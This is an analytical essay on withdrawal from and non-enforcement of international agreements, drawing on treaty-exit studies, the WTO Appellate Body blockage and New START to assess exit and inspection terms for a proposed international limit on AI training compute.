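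Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, finds most support for the second explanation. After a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7 to 8 per cent fewer treaties that the departing state belongs to, while countries that were never members of the abandoned treaty do not significantly change their behaviour.

Schmidt's study covers 2,579 treaties with three or more parties between 1945 and 2010. It includes only cases in which one state left and the others stayed, and only the first such exit from each treaty, because one exit can prompt another. This leaves 222 exits. Schmidt matched members of each treaty with similar non-members that had cooperated with the departing state to about the same extent, then compared how many of that state's other treaties each group joined before and after the exit. Exits were associated with an average of 7.9 per cent fewer ratifications by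 remaining members over seven years, or about 339 instead of 368 for a typical treaty with 25 members.

Cooperation did not fall significantly in the two years before the exit was announced, which is evidence against the third explanation. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. Schmidt also describes France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO status of forces agreement, which angered the other members and made them want to punish France even though they had expected it.

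Organisations usually survive when a member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) finds that one in six departures from an international organisation is followed by the organisation's end, though the departure does not necessarily cause it. The paper also finds that losing founding members can hasten the end, while the exit of an economically powerful state seems to help the organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns.

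A later paper by Schmidt finds something similar for treaties. After a member leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it faster, but reform of other treaties slows.

#### Why the averages may not apply to a training limit

Helfer and Schmidt both exclude treaties with only two parties, so their figures do not cover the ABM and INF exits. They exclude these treaties because no members remain to study after one party leaves, and because the records often do not show who ended the treaty. But the most important limits on American and Russian weapons came from two-party treaties, and an AI agreement might begin as one between the United States and China.

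Even among larger treaties, only 9 of the 222 exits Schmidt studied were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. Schmidt found that leaving a security or economic treaty also damages cooperation on other subjects. But this finding comes from a combined group of 129 exits, almost all from economic treaties. It may also be true of security treaties, but nine exits provide little evidence of that.

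The averages also do not distinguish between states. A 7.9 per cent fall in ratifications harms a country that depends on new treaties, but it would hardly deter a government that believed it was about to lose its lead in AI. For the other side, losing a single treaty could matter far more than 29 missing ratifications. An organisation that survives the exit of a powerful member must also be able to do useful work without it, which would be much harder for an agreement limiting AI training if the United States or China left.

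### Should an exit be easy?

Negotiators have good reason to include a withdrawal clause. A government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out is more willing to join, and may accept stricter obligations, if it knows it can leave. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, compare the clause to insurance because it protects a state if other members leave or conditions change. They add that a long notice period also protects the state against another member's sudden exit.

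The objection to a withdrawal clause is that every other member can use it too. If a partner can leave whenever the agreement becomes inconvenient, its promise is worth less, and the rest have less reason to spend money on complying. Helfer describes the negotiators' task as making exit easy enough that states will join but hard enough that they will not leave opportunistically.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both effects can occur. Suppose a state loses 40 at the outset by joining, because it has to move chips and cancel projects. It then gains 10 a year for ten years if things go well, or loses 30 a year if they go badly. The state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will go badly.

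With no exit, the expected value of joining is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 − 40 = −60

so the state refuses. If it can leave on one year's notice, it will lose only 30 in the bad case, and the value becomes

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 − 40 = 21

so it joins. But its partner can leave on the same terms. Let p be the probability that the partner does so after the first year even though things are going well, which would leave the state with a benefit of 10 instead of 100. The value is then

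0.7 × (100 − 90p) − 9 − 40 = 21 − 63p

Once p is greater than one-third, the state is better off staying out, so the exit clause makes the agreement attractive only to a state that trusts its partner. The United States can elect a new president every four years, and the president can probably leave a treaty without Congress's approval, so China might estimate p to be quite high.

If an agreement bars withdrawal, a government that badly wants to stop complying may cheat instead. Cheating on a training limit would be worse than withdrawing with notice, because the other states would have no warning and would keep to the limit while the violator got ahead.

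Finke would include a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up with its members. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy.

The naval treaty is a mixed precedent. Finke's appendix gives its minimum term as about 14 years in one place and 24 in another, but the treaty itself set the earliest end date at 31 December 1936, less than 15 years after signature. No party had a right to leave before then, but any of them could end the treaty for all five on that date by giving two years' notice. Japan, which had come to resent a limit lower than Britain's and America's, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

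The fixed term therefore kept a dissatisfied power in the treaty, but only until the term ended. Battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide, which probably helped. Few governments would promise to stay under a training limit for 14 years when they cannot predict what a training run of 10^24 operations will be able to produce four years from now.

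## Staying in the agreement while blocking its enforcement

The United States has belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) since it opened in 1995, and it still defends itself in disputes and takes part in decisions. But it blocks every new appointment to the WTO's appeals tribunal, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. A government that disliked a limit on AI training could similarly stay in the agreement while blocking its enforcement.

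A state withholds enforcement when it remains a party to an agreement but prevents the inspections, rulings or penalties that would make members comply. This may be legal. If China trained a model above the cap, it would violate the agreement, perhaps seriously enough to commit a material breach, but if it voted against inspecting one of its data centres, it would only be using its vote. A state that lawfully suspends a treaty acts more openly, because it must give a legal ground and tell the others what it has stopped doing. A state that withholds enforcement also keeps its seat, which it would lose by withdrawing, and the others usually stay bound because nobody has committed a violation that would release them.

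| Form | Example | Did the act itself break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking appointments | The United States and the WTO's appeals tribunal, since 2017 | Disputed: the rules require members to fill vacancies, but only by consensus |
| Vetoing findings, or the people who make them | Russia ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, March 2024 | No |
| Refusing inspectors | Iran barred several experienced nuclear inspectors, September 2023 | Disputed: Iran had a right to object to individuals |
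| Withholding money | The United States owed the UN over $1 billion in the late 1990s | Yes, in the UN's view |
| Declining to prosecute one's own companies | Britain dropped a bribery investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems, December 2006 | Disputed |

Russia had voted for the sanctions on North Korea, and its later veto left them in force. But the veto closed the panel that reported violations, soon after the panel had described suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia. A member can also withhold payments to reopen an agreement's terms. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of the American debt to the UN on conditions that included a smaller American share of the budget, and the other members cut that share the following year.

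### How the WTO lost its appeals tribunal

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders, including the United States, reversed that rule. A panel hears each dispute first, and its decision now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, which the winner is unlikely to do. In return, the loser gained a right to appeal to a standing Appellate Body, which can uphold, change or reverse a panel's legal interpretations, as Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

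The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a note by Japan's trade ministry. Members serve a four-year term and may serve a second. Unlike panel rulings, appointments need a consensus, so one government's objection keeps a seat empty.

The Obama administration used this power in 2016 to deny a South Korean member a second term because it disagreed with rulings he had helped write. The first Trump administration then refused all appointments. Members' terms expired one after another from June 2017, and in December 2019 two of the last three members left. The remaining member could not hear a case alone, so in two and a half years the United States had shut down the tribunal without winning a vote or overturning a ruling. The last member left about a year later.

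Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* says that the Biden administration kept blocking appointments to the WTO Appellate Body and wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of wider reform. About 130 countries regularly propose filling the seats. The United States blocked the proposal for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

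#### Appeals into the void

When a government loses a WTO dispute and appeals, the members cannot adopt the panel's ruling until the appeal is over. There is nobody to hear the appeal, so it never ends, the ruling does not become binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the United States appealed a panel ruling to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States blocks appointments to it. The panel had upheld China's complaint about American tax credits for clean energy. At the same meeting, the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Governments that want the Appellate Body restored also file appeals that it cannot hear. The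 European Union and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on EU steel duties in November 2025, though the EU had asked Indonesia to use arbitration instead.

The WTO's legal director put the number of appeals into the void at 25 in September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* article attributes a higher figure to the WTO, 32 by April 2025. The higher count may include appeals filed before December 2019 that the Appellate Body never heard.

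How badly this has damaged the system is debatable. Lester wrote in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that losing governments had appealed most panel reports into the void, which made WTO obligations extremely difficult to enforce. According to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a "myth" that the system does not function. She has a point, since panels still hear cases and many losing governments choose not to appeal.

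But governments seem to use the system much less than before. The Jakarta Post cites WTO data showing 55 new cases as of October 2026. If that count starts in December 2019, governments have filed about eight cases a year, down from about 24 a year before then. In November, Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can also block that ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal.

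#### What the United States objects to

The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) stresses that American concerns have "persisted across U.S. Administrations". (The DSB is the WTO's dispute settlement body.) Some complaints are about procedure. The Appellate Body had 90 days to decide an appeal but often took longer, and members whose terms had ended stayed on to finish their cases. The Appellate Body also expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, although WTO rules reserve authoritative interpretations for the member governments.

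The main complaint is that the tribunal created obligations governments had never negotiated. It repeatedly restricted the duties the United States may charge on goods sold below their normal price. A 2011 ruling also made it harder to treat Chinese state-owned companies as part of the Chinese state, and therefore harder to act against the subsidies those companies pass on.

Many other governments thought the United States was partly right. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the 90-day deadline and told the tribunal not to add obligations. The United States rejected it, arguing that the existing rules already required this and the tribunal had ignored them. That was reasonable, but it left the other governments unsure what would end the block. In April 2026 the American delegation was still saying that members had not addressed its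 "fundamental concerns" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

Trade ministers promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. Their officials drafted detailed improvements to panel procedure but could not agree on appeals, and they missed the deadline. By February 2026 the talks had more or less stopped, according to Kanth's sources. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador took over as chair of the dispute settlement body in April, which raised hopes of reviving the talks. In late October Okonjo-Iweala said that reform was moving "much more slowly than we'd like".

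#### The substitute arrangement

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia, Mexico and other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They agreed in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States has not. By the time Britain joined, the arrangement covered more than half of world trade.

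By the end of July 2025, the arbitrators had decided two appeals. In December 2022 they ruled mostly for the EU in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips, and in July 2025 they ruled for the EU against China in a dispute over patent lawsuits. Two decisions in five years is not many, but the arrangement may also work by discouraging appeals. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists cases from 2020 to 2022 in which the parties went to arbitration or gave up their right to appeal.

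Countries that agree to a substitute for the Appellate Body can therefore settle disputes with each other, but they cannot make the United States take part. If Washington or Beijing blocked inspections under an AI agreement, Britain and Japan could still inspect each other's data centres, but they would learn nothing about training in the blocking country.

### New START: keeping the limits without the inspections

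New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which satellites cannot detect.

Both governments paused the inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He did not withdraw from the treaty, and the Kremlin promised to respect the caps on nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control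 ends* (2026). Russia also said it would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped sending the data the treaty required.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid. New START allowed withdrawal but had no provision for suspension, so Russia relied on general treaty law and accused the United States of violations. The United States kept to the treaty's caps but responded with what it called reversible countermeasures. It stopped sending its own twice-yearly data in March 2023. From June it also stopped reporting the location of missiles and launchers, withheld flight data from missile tests and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas.

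For the next three years, each side said it was observing the limits, but neither could still inspect the other's sites to check. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it for part of the year. Inspections could have made this assessment more definite. Outside experts put each side's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). That does not prove either country broke the limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

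The suspended treaty was probably better than none, since neither side is known to have built far beyond the caps. But the lack of inspections later became an argument against keeping the caps. Putin offered in 2025 to observe them for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer. He said Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty, and he wanted a new one that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

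The day after, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible, but it dismissed the idea of informally observing the old limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later there was still no dialogue, Kommersant reported. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

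Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times (*Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). They set no timetable, and their statement did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*). China still wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang (*Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

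#### The conventional forces treaty

Russia had already suspended another arms treaty in December 2007, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia complained that NATO countries had not ratified an updated version. They had refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

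This time Russia rejected the limits as well as the inspections. NATO countries kept sending it their data for almost four years, hoping it would return, and stopped in November 2011. Russia formally left in November 2023, nearly sixteen years after the suspension began. Under New START, the United States had matched Russia's steps within months, but inspections did not resume in either case.

### Can China or the United States block an inspection of itself?

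Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could stay in the agreement while blocking its enforcement. Article III requires consensus among the members of the Executive Council for all "proactive" decisions, and Article X requires it for challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a party suspects a violation. Neither article requires the United States or China to abstain when the suspected site is its own. Either could also withhold consent to protect a third country.

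An inspected state can obstruct a visit even after the Council approves it, because both the requesting and the inspected party must approve the inspection team. Under the draft, the technical body maintains lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some disputes, but a government could refuse to put anyone competent on the lists.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Even so, no member has ever requested one. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and a fruitless search would embarrass the accuser.

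The consensus rule affects other decisions too.

| Decision in the MIRI draft | What happens if the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|
| Approving a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The run cannot start |
| Holding a challenge inspection | Inspectors stay out |
| Finding a violation and calling for sanctions | There is no official finding |
| Appointing a Director-General | The post stays empty |
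| Adopting the budget | The technical body has no new money |
| Military or other protective action by one party | The action can go ahead |

For training runs, refusing to cooperate makes the agreement stricter. If China recalled its inspectors from American data centres, no American company could lawfully start a medium-sized run. The United States could block Chinese companies in the same way, so each government could retaliate against the other. But neither could stop a secret run this way, because its developer would not have asked for approval.

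The Director-General's post is the closest parallel to the Appellate Body. The draft does not provide for an acting Director-General when the four-year term ends. If one member blocked a successor, the agreement might lose the only official who can lower the training limit in an emergency. A rule that the incumbent stays until the Council appoints a successor would prevent this.

#### Routes that do not need the Council

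Scher and colleagues expected that the United States and China would not rely on a shared body. The draft lets each country gather its own intelligence and forbids the others to interfere with it or to conceal their activities. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American analyst could therefore compare China's declared chips with factory output and satellite images. Whistleblowers can report violations anonymously, and the parties must offer them asylum.

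Suppose the United States detects an undeclared site in China with enough power for 50,000 H100 chips and asks for an explanation. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify, and it replies that the site is used for weather forecasting. The United States then requests a challenge inspection, and China votes against it.

At half their maximum speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 11 hours and more than ten times as many in five days. The deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they leave enough time for a training run well above the limit.

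China's refusal would be weak evidence of a violation, since a government might also refuse inspectors because it was hiding a military computer. The United States would know more than before but would have no official finding to show other countries. It could still impose sanctions on its own. Article XII also lets any party take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and air strikes, as a last resort if there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The party does not need the Council's approval beforehand. The Council reviews the action later, but if its findings need consensus, the attacker can block any criticism.

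Intelligence, military strikes and sanctions would work much better against a small country than between the United States and China. Intelligence can locate a data centre but may not reveal what its chips are computing. Bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would do it over a suspicion. Both countries would also hesitate to use sanctions, because they trade heavily with each other.

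A veto is nevertheless a reasonable demand for a government that will have foreign inspectors in its data centres. With only two members, majority voting would give the same result as consensus. If the accused member could not vote, the accuser would decide alone, which amounts to inspection on demand. New START gave each side that right within a yearly quota, and the MIRI draft already allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That quota would limit harassment even without a veto. But an inspected state can still refuse to admit inspectors, as happened under New START.

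### When a government leaves its own companies alone

A government can also decline to enforce an agreement at home, which requires no veto. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials to win arms contracts. Britain belonged to an international convention that requires its members to prosecute such bribery. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and in December the office dropped the case. Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that the decision to drop it was lawful.

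The convention's members regularly review one another's enforcement, so the others could see what Britain had done, and their reviewers criticised it. The United States ran its own investigation, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty there and paid $400 million. The United States could act because some of the conduct fell under American law. It would find it harder to act against a Chinese laboratory that trained a model in China and had no business abroad.

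The MIRI draft requires each party to create or empower an agency that can penalise forbidden research, and to pass the necessary laws. But each government decides how many investigators to hire and which cases to pursue. Even a clear statute may go unenforced. Congress banned TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban while he arranged a sale. The app went offline for less than a day in January, and Apple and Google kept it out of their American app stores until 13 February. It then stayed available for the rest of the year.

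Outsiders could observe much of this. In the United States, they could read the agency's budget, count its staff and follow its court cases. Chinese budgets and prosecutions are much less public, so foreign governments would rely more on interviews with researchers and on the auditors whom the draft lets the United States and China place inside some high-risk organisations. Chip deliveries and electricity use would be partly visible in both countries. A surprisingly capable new model would also raise suspicion, though better algorithms could explain it.

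The number of prosecutions would be a poor measure of enforcement, because a count of zero could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. A better test would be to give the government evidence of a particular illegal training run and see whether it stops the run, opens a case and imposes a penalty large enough to matter. A slow response would still be ambiguous in the United States, where a company could delay an honest regulator in court for years.

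## How much warning an exit from a training limit would give

A state leaving a training limit would have to give four months' notice under Finke's proposal and twelve under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other members would get that much warning only if the state kept to the limit during the notice period, because a country with a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run within weeks of deciding to do so.

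### Why one proposal gives four months and the other twelve

Finke imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to a five-year cap on the computation used in training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events.

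The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke wants a member that notices this to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Based on Epoch AI's data, Finke estimates that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest schedule planned for a gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, is twelve months.

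The fastest possible data centre would take four months to build. If a member gave four months' notice of withdrawal when a non-member started building one, it would be free to train above the limit when the data centre opened. If the notice period were twelve months, the non-member could train above the limit for eight months before the member was free to do so. Four months would be a short notice period for a treaty, but not an unusual one.

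This reasoning depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to the computation that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If the limit were 10^24 operations, as in the MIRI draft, an outsider could reach it with about 260 H100 chips running for ninety days. The outsider would not have to build anything large, so construction would give no warning. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases.

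The twelve-month withdrawal period in Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to protect the remaining members. During that year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems after it leaves. It must place its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still be subject to the draft's protective actions if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence.

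These terms would not help a member in Finke's scenario, because it would have to give up its chips before it could race the outsider. Scher and colleagues propose that members stop the outsider instead, first with export controls and sanctions, and with force as a last resort.

### How long a departing state would need

Suppose a state has a monitored data centre with 500,000 H100-equivalents that serve existing models to customers. To train a new model, the state has to stop serving customers, load the training software and data, and make the chips work together on one task. This might take days at a site designed for both jobs and much longer at one that lacks fast connections between its chips. The timeline below assumes two weeks.

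The training time follows from the number of chips, if they run at half their maximum speed.

| Size of the run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10^25 | 23 days | 2.3 days | 11 hours |
| 10^26 | 7.7 months | 23 days | 4.7 days |
| 10^27 | 6.4 years | 7.7 months | 47 days |

Real runs can take longer than this method estimates. It gives 38 days for DeepSeek-V3 on its 2,048 chips, but the main training took about 54 days. Developers also spend time refining and testing a model afterwards, though a government in a hurry could shorten that work.

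A run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, would therefore take the state about 19 days, including the two weeks to switch the chips over.

| What the departing state does | When it finishes the run, counted from its notice |
|---|---|
| Gives four months' notice and keeps to the limit until release | About 4½ months |
| Gives twelve months' notice and keeps to the limit, but keeps its chips | About 12½ months |
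| Gives twelve months' notice, gives up its chips, then builds a new data centre in 4 to 12 months | About 16 to 24 months |
| Starts switching its chips over on the day it gives notice | 19 days |

Doubling the switching time would add two weeks to most of these figures, and a run ten times as large would add six weeks, but whether the state obeys the limit during the notice period can change the warning by almost a year. Construction time matters only if the state has given up its chips. It would then also have to buy new ones, and the members would try to stop the sale.

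#### What the other members could do

Suppose China gives four months' notice on 1 March and the United States does the same a week later. If both observe the notice period, Chinese developers may exceed the limit from 1 July and American developers from 8 July. With twelve months' notice, the difference would still be a week. A longer period would give the two governments more time to negotiate, but it would hardly affect who was ahead.

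If Chinese developers started training on 1 March anyway, American companies would still have to wait until 8 July under the four-month rule, or until the following March under the twelve-month rule. A long notice period can therefore hurt the members that obey it. The United States could suspend its obligations because of China's breach, but it would first need evidence that satisfied its lawyers and allies. Negotiators could avoid this problem with a clause that frees every other member as soon as a departing state exceeds the limit or expels the inspectors.

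On-site inspectors would probably notice within days that the chips had stopped serving customers. Without them, detection would depend on equipment that governments have not yet installed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying how data centres use their chips appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort, but one such scheme would need new verification hardware in the data centres. Expelling the inspectors would be a warning too, though it would not show how far the training had progressed.

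### Would the leader's advantage last through the notice period?

Finke cites Epoch AI's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped while China carried on, China would probably take longer than seven months to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why with a model in which a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to copy.

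If both countries had been moving at the same pace, a lead of L months would last

T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Applied to a seven-month lead, the formula gives 9.7 months if half of China's progress comes from copying and about 14 months if four-fifths does. If China copies nothing, the lead lasts exactly seven months. So American companies could safely wait out a four-month notice period in all three cases, but a twelve-month period only if China depended heavily on copying.

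The formula holds the follower's own research speed constant, but Gan's full model lets both countries keep adding chips during a pause, with computing capacity doubling every six months. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. It would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it broke out a year later, and 5.7 months if it broke out after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries' AI models never changed. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months if it broke out at the start.

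A treaty's notice period would therefore protect the leader less each year. China would be in a worse position from the start. If American companies exceeded the training limit first, China would have no lead to use up while it waited, so it has good reason to ask for limits on American chips as well as a notice period.

Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They describe secret violations rather than announced exits, and several inputs come from a scenario. Being overtaken for a while also might not be decisive. In the main example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would fall behind a follower that cheated from the start, but would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

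#### Deterring a breakout

Gan also asks how good monitoring must be to make cheating unattractive. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers in time, and 1.0 from an open race. If its rival would catch it in time with probability p and restart the race, cheating is worth

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This falls below 2.5 once p exceeds about 32 per cent. Inspectors would not need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, but at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

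As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32 per cent chance, and faster monitoring costs more. With the costs Gan chose, both countries would find the agreement worth paying for until almost 19 months into the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its own training, this period would fall to about 11 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32 months.

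#### More chips make a later breakdown more dangerous

Several of Gan's inputs are based on Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would pause progress in AI software but keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the added chips would make a later breakdown much more dangerous. In Forethought's figures, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes AI systems improve their successors about five times faster. AI systems would therefore improve their successors about 25 (5²) times faster than without the extra chips if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

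The extra chips could also help with safety research, which is why Plan A keeps them. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* judges the breakdown of a deal to be a bigger risk than a covert project, so how fast a deal could break down deserves at least as much attention as hidden data centres.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to keep this time at a year or more. *AI breakout time*, an online essay from September 2026, proposes the same approach for AI. Governments would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to develop dangerous capabilities from there. Under the proposal, these include the ability to self-improve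 without human help and the ability to help people carry out biological attacks.

The three-year target leaves room for error, because each new model speeds up work on the next, making progress towards danger harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The essay's author would rather aim for three years of warning and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The author expects fully self-improving AI within one or two years at the current pace, so a pause would have to restrict chips tightly and probably destroy some existing models, including GPT-6.

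This is a different measure from the 19 days in the timeline. A state could break the legal limit in hours or days, but nobody knows whether it would then be years from anything that threatened other countries or only one large run away. For Iran, physicists could calculate how much uranium a bomb needs, and inspectors could measure how much the country had. The limit on training operations is easy to define but is a poor measure of danger. The two-to-three-year target does address the danger, though it relies on one writer's estimate.

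Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their draft leaves breakout time too short because it lets countries keep their chips. They write that if governments scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using current AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to make up for the shorter warning.

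### Could the MIRI exit terms work?

#### Duties that outlast membership

A state's duties under a treaty end when it leaves, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 70 of the Vienna Convention). Most of Article XV does not need such a provision, because the state has to give up its chips during the notice year, while it is still a member. But the article does not expressly forbid the state to buy new chips after it leaves. The accompanying notes describe the state as having forgone the right to AI infrastructure, which goes much further than the text. If the negotiators meant the ban to be permanent, they would have to write that into the treaty.

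Article XV also does not make release depend on certification. A state could refuse to hand over its chips, wait out the year and leave with them, though it would still be responsible for the violation. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a model for a stricter rule. It requires twelve months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep a state bound until inspectors certified that it had disarmed.

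Such a rule would give the certifiers great power over a state that wanted to leave. If the United States gave notice, China could prolong US membership by finding fault with every inspection. The United States might be able to obstruct the process too, since the Council decides by consensus and Article XV does not settle whether a departing member keeps its vote.

#### What happens to nuclear material after an exit

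Governments faced a similar problem after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The standard inspection agreement under that treaty lasts only while a country remains a member, so a country could import a reactor for peaceful use, leave the treaty, and lawfully end the inspections.

In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged exporters of nuclear technology to close this gap through their contracts (Resolution 1887). A buyer would agree that if it ended its inspection agreement, inspections of the imported material and equipment would continue and the supplier would have the right to demand everything back. American law already requires that right in most civilian nuclear agreements. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed that the Security Council go further and decide in advance that any country found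 in violation of its inspection agreement must keep its nuclear sites under inspection even if it left the treaty.

A contract for AI chips could contain the same two promises. They would matter most to countries that import chips, and a supplier could enforce them by refusing repairs, software updates and replacements. They would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and their effect on China would decline as it makes more of its own. Similarly, a right of return would not have covered the reactor that produced North Korea's plutonium, because North Korea built it itself.

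#### Force against a state that has left

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention bars a treaty from creating obligations for a state that has not consented to them. This clearly protects a country that never joined. A former member is in a weaker position because, when it ratified, it accepted Article XV, under which it would remain subject to protective action after withdrawing.

Consent to that clause would still not make an air strike lawful. The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states (Article 2) and prevails over any conflicting treaty (Article 103). The two recognised exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act first. Some governments accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training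 a model is not an armed attack, and the danger from it might be months away or never arrive. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

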